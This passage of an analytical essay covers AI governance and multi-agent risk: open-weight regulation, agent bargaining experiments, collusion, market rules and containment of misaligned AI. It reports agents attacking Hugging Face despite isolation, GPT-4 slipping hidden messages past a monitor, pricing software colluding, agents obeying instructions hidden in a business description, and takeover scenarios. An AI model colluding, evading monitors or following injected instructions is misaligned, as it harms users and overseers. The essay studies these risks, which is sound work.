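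Customers often don't know how much computing power the original model took. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models that pose a risk on a very large scale, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Maiwald and colleagues assume that a modern AI chip does about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations an hour and costs $4 an hour. On those figures, the larger threshold is

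(10²⁵ / 3) / (1.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

or about $11 million. The smaller one is about $110,000.

Almost nobody who customises a model will spend that much. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples can cost about $9 on Tinker, and roughly that many examples were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The computing power used for fine-tuning is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

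A low threshold would make thousands of small firms do paperwork meant for companies like OpenAI, and regulators couldn't read it all. The AI Act also has separate, risk-based rules for AI systems, so a hospital may have duties because of what its system does even if it never becomes a model provider. Those rules should fit small deployers better, but the Act is expected to take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). A modest improvement would be to require anyone who publishes or sells a variant to say which base model it came from and which safety tests they repeated.

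### The American debate over banning open weights

In July 2026, US officials discussed restrictions, a much blunter remedy, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meanwhile, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026) recounts in *open weights* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not.

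*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei then denied ever wanting a ban. He did want mandatory safety tests for all models, open and closed, before release, and he called for measures to slow China's AI development. Masnick thought these policies would ban everything that makes open models good, and pointed out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. A group representing nearly 200 start-ups said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies. The US government had dropped the idea of a ban by September.

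Developers of open-weight models have a stronger argument than convenience for start-ups. Hrant Kostanyan, who works on governance at the developer Reflection, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that open weights keep prices down, reduce the damage if one provider fails or changes its terms, and let hospitals and small firms use advanced AI without sending their data to anyone. They also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. Research on emergent misalignment supports that last point, since the studies by Schreiber and Goldstein and by Domingues and colleagues could compare so many models only because the weights were public.

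Kostanyan also writes that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because their safeguards classified the work as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. This shows that restrictions can hurt defenders, though a provider could also solve the problem by giving approved security teams a less restricted model.

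He concedes that nobody can recall weights after their release, but argues that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do. That standard is sensible, but it doesn't always favour openness. A model no better than the ones people can already download adds very little risk, while a far better one gives everyone, including criminals, skills that were previously available only through companies that could monitor their customers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Defenders therefore have that long to prepare, and whether it is enough depends on how hard attacks are to stop.

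An American ban would have done little to restrict the models that prompted it. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, people already have copies, and Chinese developers don't need US permission to publish more. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain points in the supply chain. A ban might also have failed in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but wants any licensing system to protect speech either way.

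Others would rather have America compete with Chinese open-weight models. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Better American models could draw deployers away from Chinese ones, but they could not be recalled after release either.

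Mandatory testing is more practical than a ban, but for the strongest open models it could have nearly the same effect. A closed model can pass a safety test with the help of filters that its provider maintains. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove such filters, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing what an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning. An open model could fail that test even if an equally capable closed model passed the ordinary one. One reason to treat them differently is that the provider can still withdraw a closed model if the testers missed something, though open-weight developers would call the difference unfair.

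## What happens when agents that serve different people deal with each other?

Even if every organisation customised its model safely, the agents would still have to deal with one another. A shopper's agent will haggle with a shop's agent, and two companies' agents will compete for the same supplier. Each agent could do what its user wants and still help produce a result that all the users dislike.

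Imagine two fishing companies that share a lake, each with an agent that decides how much to catch. The table gives the companies' yearly profits in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B's agent holds back | B's agent overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's agent earns more by overfishing, whatever B's agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B's agent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B's agent overfishes. B's agent is in the same position, so two perfectly loyal agents end up with 1 each, although both companies could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making the agents more loyal can't fix it, because they overfish out of loyalty to their own companies.

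A binding agreement can fix it. If the companies sign a contract with a fine of more than 2 for overfishing, each agent does better by holding back. Repeated dealings can also work. Suppose each agent holds back until the other overfishes, and then overfishes for good. If there is at least a 50% chance each year that the companies will still be sharing the lake the next year, cheating no longer pays. (At exactly 50%, holding back and cheating both bring in an expected total of 6.)

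Agents built on the same base model may have another way to avoid overfishing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some decision theorists think an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. On that view, holding back is better here if the two agents choose alike more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the time. Others object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A still does better by overfishing.

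### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into three types, based on whether the agents share goals and whether other people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that other people don't want, such as price-fixing.

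Customising models can cause miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while unmodified models failed in only 2 of 40. Newer agents could often avoid this by telling each other which way they were going. Such problems should become rarer as AI gets better at communicating, except where there is no time to talk.

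Conflict may not fade as agents become more capable, because they also get better at pursuing their users' side of a dispute. In one test, groups of agents had to share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of 15 language models, the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs. Once one agent took too much, the others often took more too. In another experiment, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts even when they had peaceful options. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date, but the incentives haven't changed.

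The best real-world evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations. The software apparently learned that high prices were profitable without being told to collude.

The table for the lake also describes petrol stations, if "hold back" means keeping prices high and "overfish" means cutting them. The stations earn 3 each if they all keep prices high and 1 each if they all cut them, but drivers are better off with the lower prices. Anything that helps agents reach and keep agreements can therefore help them collude. Collusion may also be hard to detect. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

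### Do people with stronger agents get better deals?

The most realistic of several experiments on this question is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each person had $100 to spend. An AI interviewer asked them what they wanted to trade, and the agents then acted without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

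The company also ran three parallel markets for research. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model at the time, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The average price was about $20. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

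People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they got worse prices. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic sells both models and the participants were volunteers from its staff, so the exact price gap may not hold elsewhere. But the participants' failure to notice the gap counts against the theory that competition protects users, which depends on users being able to tell which model serves them best.

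Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Compared with deals between two strong models, weak models earned about 9.5% less as sellers and paid about 2% more as buyers. The weak models also made mistakes a careful person would avoid. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, and some buyers revealed their budget and then paid more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets bargained less hard, so richer users could lose out as well.

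Research on deals between businesses has found similar results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a more capable model captured more of the possible gains in supply-chain talks and was less likely to accept a contract that left its own side worse off. The agents in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) largely ignored bargaining power, and typical sale prices stayed between $225,000 and $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak.

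How much this matters depends partly on who can use the best models. The gap between users could be small if a few companies sell the same strong agent to everyone at a low price, but large if people run small private models on their phones while shops use frontier models in data centres. Zhu and colleagues worry about the second case.

### How well do whole markets of agents work?

A market also needs agents to find each other and compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. An order counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and the researchers measured the customer's gain as the order's value to them minus its price.

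When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, agents using the best models came close to the ideal result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that the agents took the first acceptable offer. Depending on the model, they chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. In a market like that, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from serving better food. Some agents were also easy to cheat. When a business hid fake instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent it all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

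*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested AI agents in markets where sellers knew more than buyers. The agents took part in the market more readily than people had in the same experiment, but their trade went to fewer sellers. All these models are at least a generation old, and developers could probably train agents to wait for several offers. Until someone repeats the tests with current models, it's unclear how much of the problem remains.

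### Could agents make bargaining cheap?

Sébastien Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, is much more hopeful. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many disputes privately if bargaining cost nothing. For example, a factory could pay its neighbours to accept some smoke, or the neighbours could pay it to stop. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments impose a general rule instead.

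Personal agents could make such deals worthwhile. Suppose a delivery truck would save $4 by driving down a quiet street where 20 households would each accept 10 cents for the fumes. The truck's agent can pay them $2 in total, and everyone gains. If the street has 60 households, they would want $6, so the truck takes the longer route. A ban would prevent the worthwhile trip down the smaller street, while having no rule would let the truck use the larger one even though the harm exceeds the saving. People don't negotiate over $2 today because their time is worth more than that, but an agent could do it for a fraction of a cent.

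Agents could also help people who are hard to organise. Ten thousand residents near a factory rarely act together, but Krier expects that their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. This would remove one cause of conflict on the lake, provided someone enforced the agreement.

There are several difficulties, most of which Krier acknowledges:

- Somebody has to decide who starts with which rights. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck pays them. If the truck has a right to use the road, they have to pay it to stay away, and a poor street may not be able to afford that.
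- People with better agents may get better deals. Krier suggests that governments pay for a basic agent for everyone, much as they pay for public defenders. Project Deal suggests that a basic agent could still leave its user at a disadvantage.
- Courts still have to enforce contracts, and no agent can force a government to keep its own promises.
- Some harms have no acceptable price. A person who wants to release a deadly virus isn't looking for a bargain, so Krier leaves such threats to the state.

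Private information is harder to deal with than Krier suggests in his essay, because people can still gain by bluffing even when communication is easy. He proposes that homeowners secretly tell a computer the least they would accept from a developer, and that the computer combine the figures into one offer. He argues that homeowners would do best to answer honestly, since asking for too much might prevent the deal. But suppose everybody gets the highest figure that anyone names, and the developer will pay up to $3,000 each. A homeowner who would accept $2,000 can claim $2,800 and get it.

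Transaction costs can also be useful. As a reader commented under the essay, AI has made it very easy to send tailored job applications, which makes it harder to match people to jobs. Agents may likewise flood each other with offers if communicating takes no effort.

In a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that faithfully represent people when negotiating and checking agreements. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial in which attendees' agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, expects transaction costs to fall dramatically, but says much depends on whether agents work across platforms or only on one company's. An agent that can shop only at its provider's store has little bargaining power.

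### Would aligned AIs contain misaligned ones?

Bargaining only helps with agents willing to bargain. Some AI systems may instead try to seize power, and humanity's safety could then depend on whether other AIs can stop them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many coexist, about 10% of them will share those values. They think the second case is safer, because even a minority can gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

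Whether 10% is enough depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose it takes *k* defenders to stop one equally strong attacker, and a share *s* of all AI power is aligned. The defenders can contain everyone else if *s* is at least *k*(1 − *s*), which means

s ≥ k / (1 + k)

| Defenders needed per attacker (*k*) | Aligned share needed |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |

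So the aligned 10% could win a fight against all the others only if each of them could hold off nine attackers. The value of *k* also varies with the kind of attack. It may be well below 1 for a fraudulent payment, which a bank can block easily. For an engineered virus, *k* could be far above 9, because one group can release the virus and millions of people then need protection.

The formula assumes that all the misaligned AIs fight together. If they form *m* equal groups that attack separately, the aligned share only needs to be *k*/(*k* + *m*), so with nine groups and a *k* of 9, half is enough. But the aligned AIs may not work together either. The burden of defence falls on the defender while everyone benefits, so an agent loyal only to its own user may leave the job to others. If only half of the aligned AIs help, the share needed when *k* is 1 rises from 50% to 67%. This is another prisoner's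 dilemma, and it makes user alignment a weak basis for collective defence.

The number of separate base models matters too, because variants of one base model may all be misaligned in the same way. The next table gives the chance that the aligned share is large enough, assuming all the base models have equal power and each is aligned or misaligned independently of the others.

| Number of base models | 95% chance each is aligned, *k* = 1 | 95% chance, *k* = 9 | 80% chance, *k* = 1 | 80% chance, *k* = 9 |
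|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 77% | 94% | 33% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Five base models are safer than one when defence is as easy as attack, but more dangerous when attack is much easier, because any of them can cause a disaster that the other four can't stop. With a thousand independent models, the outcome is almost certain, whether good or bad. The last row is the least realistic, since today's variants come from a handful of base models. A billion personal agents built on five base models belong in the middle row.

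Even a successful defence could be terrible for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar world on balance, but they warn that humans could become civilian casualties if powerful AIs fought each other for a long time. They accept that gambling on a single AI could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough.

### Repeated attempts and competitive pressure

A world with many AIs also gives developers more than one try at alignment. A misaligned singleton could prevent anyone from correcting it, so its makers would have to succeed the first time. If no system is that powerful, people can study what went wrong with one and build the next one differently. Most progress in aligning language models has come from this kind of trial and error. A researcher in 2015 who had to align GPT-4 without having seen a similar language model would almost certainly have failed.

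This works only if people survive each failure and notice it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met both conditions, and investigators could study the agents' messages afterwards. People might not notice a hidden loyalty, or a gradual loss of human influence, until it was too late to try again.

Competition could also undo earlier successes. Suppose careful AIs spend some of their income on looking after people, so that their resources grow by 15% per period, while careless ones reinvest everything and grow by 20%. If careful AIs start with 90% of all resources, their share after *t* periods is

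9 × 1.15ᵗ / (9 × 1.15ᵗ + 1.20ᵗ)

The careful AIs' share falls to half after about 52 periods. That is 52 years if a period is a year, but just over four if it is a month. This happens even if no AI changes its values. If *k* is 9, the careful AIs' share is below the 90% threshold from the first period on.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues more broadly that competition between companies and armies favours AIs that put their own spread ahead of human interests. Andrew Critch describes a "multipolar failure" in which automated companies trade mainly with each other and slowly use up resources that people need, without any single system staging a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues add that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces those people, the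 institutions may have less reason to serve them.

The weak point of these arguments is that customers, investors and governments choose which AIs to copy, and they can choose ones that treat people well. Krier expects agents that really serve their users to win in the market. That is plausible for benefits that users can see, but the people in Project Deal couldn't see that they were getting worse prices, and customers have little reason to pay for benefits that go to strangers. Laws can change the result by making carelessness expensive. In the example, a tax that cut the careless AIs' growth to 15% would keep the careful AIs' share at 90% indefinitely. The tax would have to apply almost everywhere, though, because careless AIs could move to places without it.

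### Rules for a population of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose rules for populations of interacting agents. They start from the idea that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find the company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, though none of them could do the whole job. Testing each agent separately would not show what the network can do.

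They want agents to trade inside a controlled market, with these main rules:

| Rule | How it would work | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has an unforgeable digital ID linked to its legal owner | Nobody can be held responsible for an anonymous agent |
| Reputation and stakes | Agents with bad records lose access, and an agent deposits money before a risky task | Cheating and broken agreements |
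| Taxes on harm to others | An agent pays more to add near-duplicate data to a shared database, for example | Costs that fall on outsiders |
| Circuit breakers | Unusual activity slows or stops trading until someone has examined it | Failures that spread faster than people can react |
| Safety certificates | Buyers pay more for agents that have passed checks | Careless agents that undercut careful ones |

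The deposits work like the fine on the lake. If an independent overseer catches every cheat, a deposit slightly above 2 makes holding back the better choice. If it catches only 40%, the deposit has to be more than 2/0.4 = 5. Deposits could also help colluding agents enforce a price-fixing deal, so Tomašev and colleagues also want software to look for suspicious patterns of trade.

They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction to stop agents from flooding one another with messages. Krier, who co-wrote the proposal, hopes in his own essay that agents will nearly eliminate such costs. The two positions are compatible if the tax is small. A tax of a tenth of a cent per interaction wouldn't stop the truck's agent from contacting 20 households, but it would make a million pointless offers cost $1,000.

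Safety checks slow agents down and use computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. They admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance, which makes certificates hard to price. Users noticed so little in Project Deal that requiring certificates for risky tasks would probably work better than relying on buyers to demand them.

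Some of the infrastructure that agents need to deal with each other already exists. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let agents reach a service, pay for it, and prove their identity and record. It found no standard for deciding who gets something when many agents want it, as auctions do in human markets.

Isolation will be harder to achieve. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the market separate from the open internet and have people check important actions. But a market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and agents may act too often for people to check. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other when they attacked Hugging Face. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests strict isolation for high-risk industries and looser rules elsewhere, and treats an unplanned, fully open agent economy as the default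 if nobody intervenes.

Whoever runs the market would also have a great deal of power. Even in a world with a billion personal agents, a single organisation that could revoke any agent's identity could shut out a political opponent as easily as a criminal. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of capture among the problems regulators need to address, and want a balance between central and decentralised oversight.

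The rules also do little to constrain an agent that doesn't need the market. Someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model to design a virus has no reason to register it or pay a deposit. Other agents in the market can refuse to deal with it, which might deprive it of money and computing power, but governments would still have to stop it with whatever defences they had built in advance.
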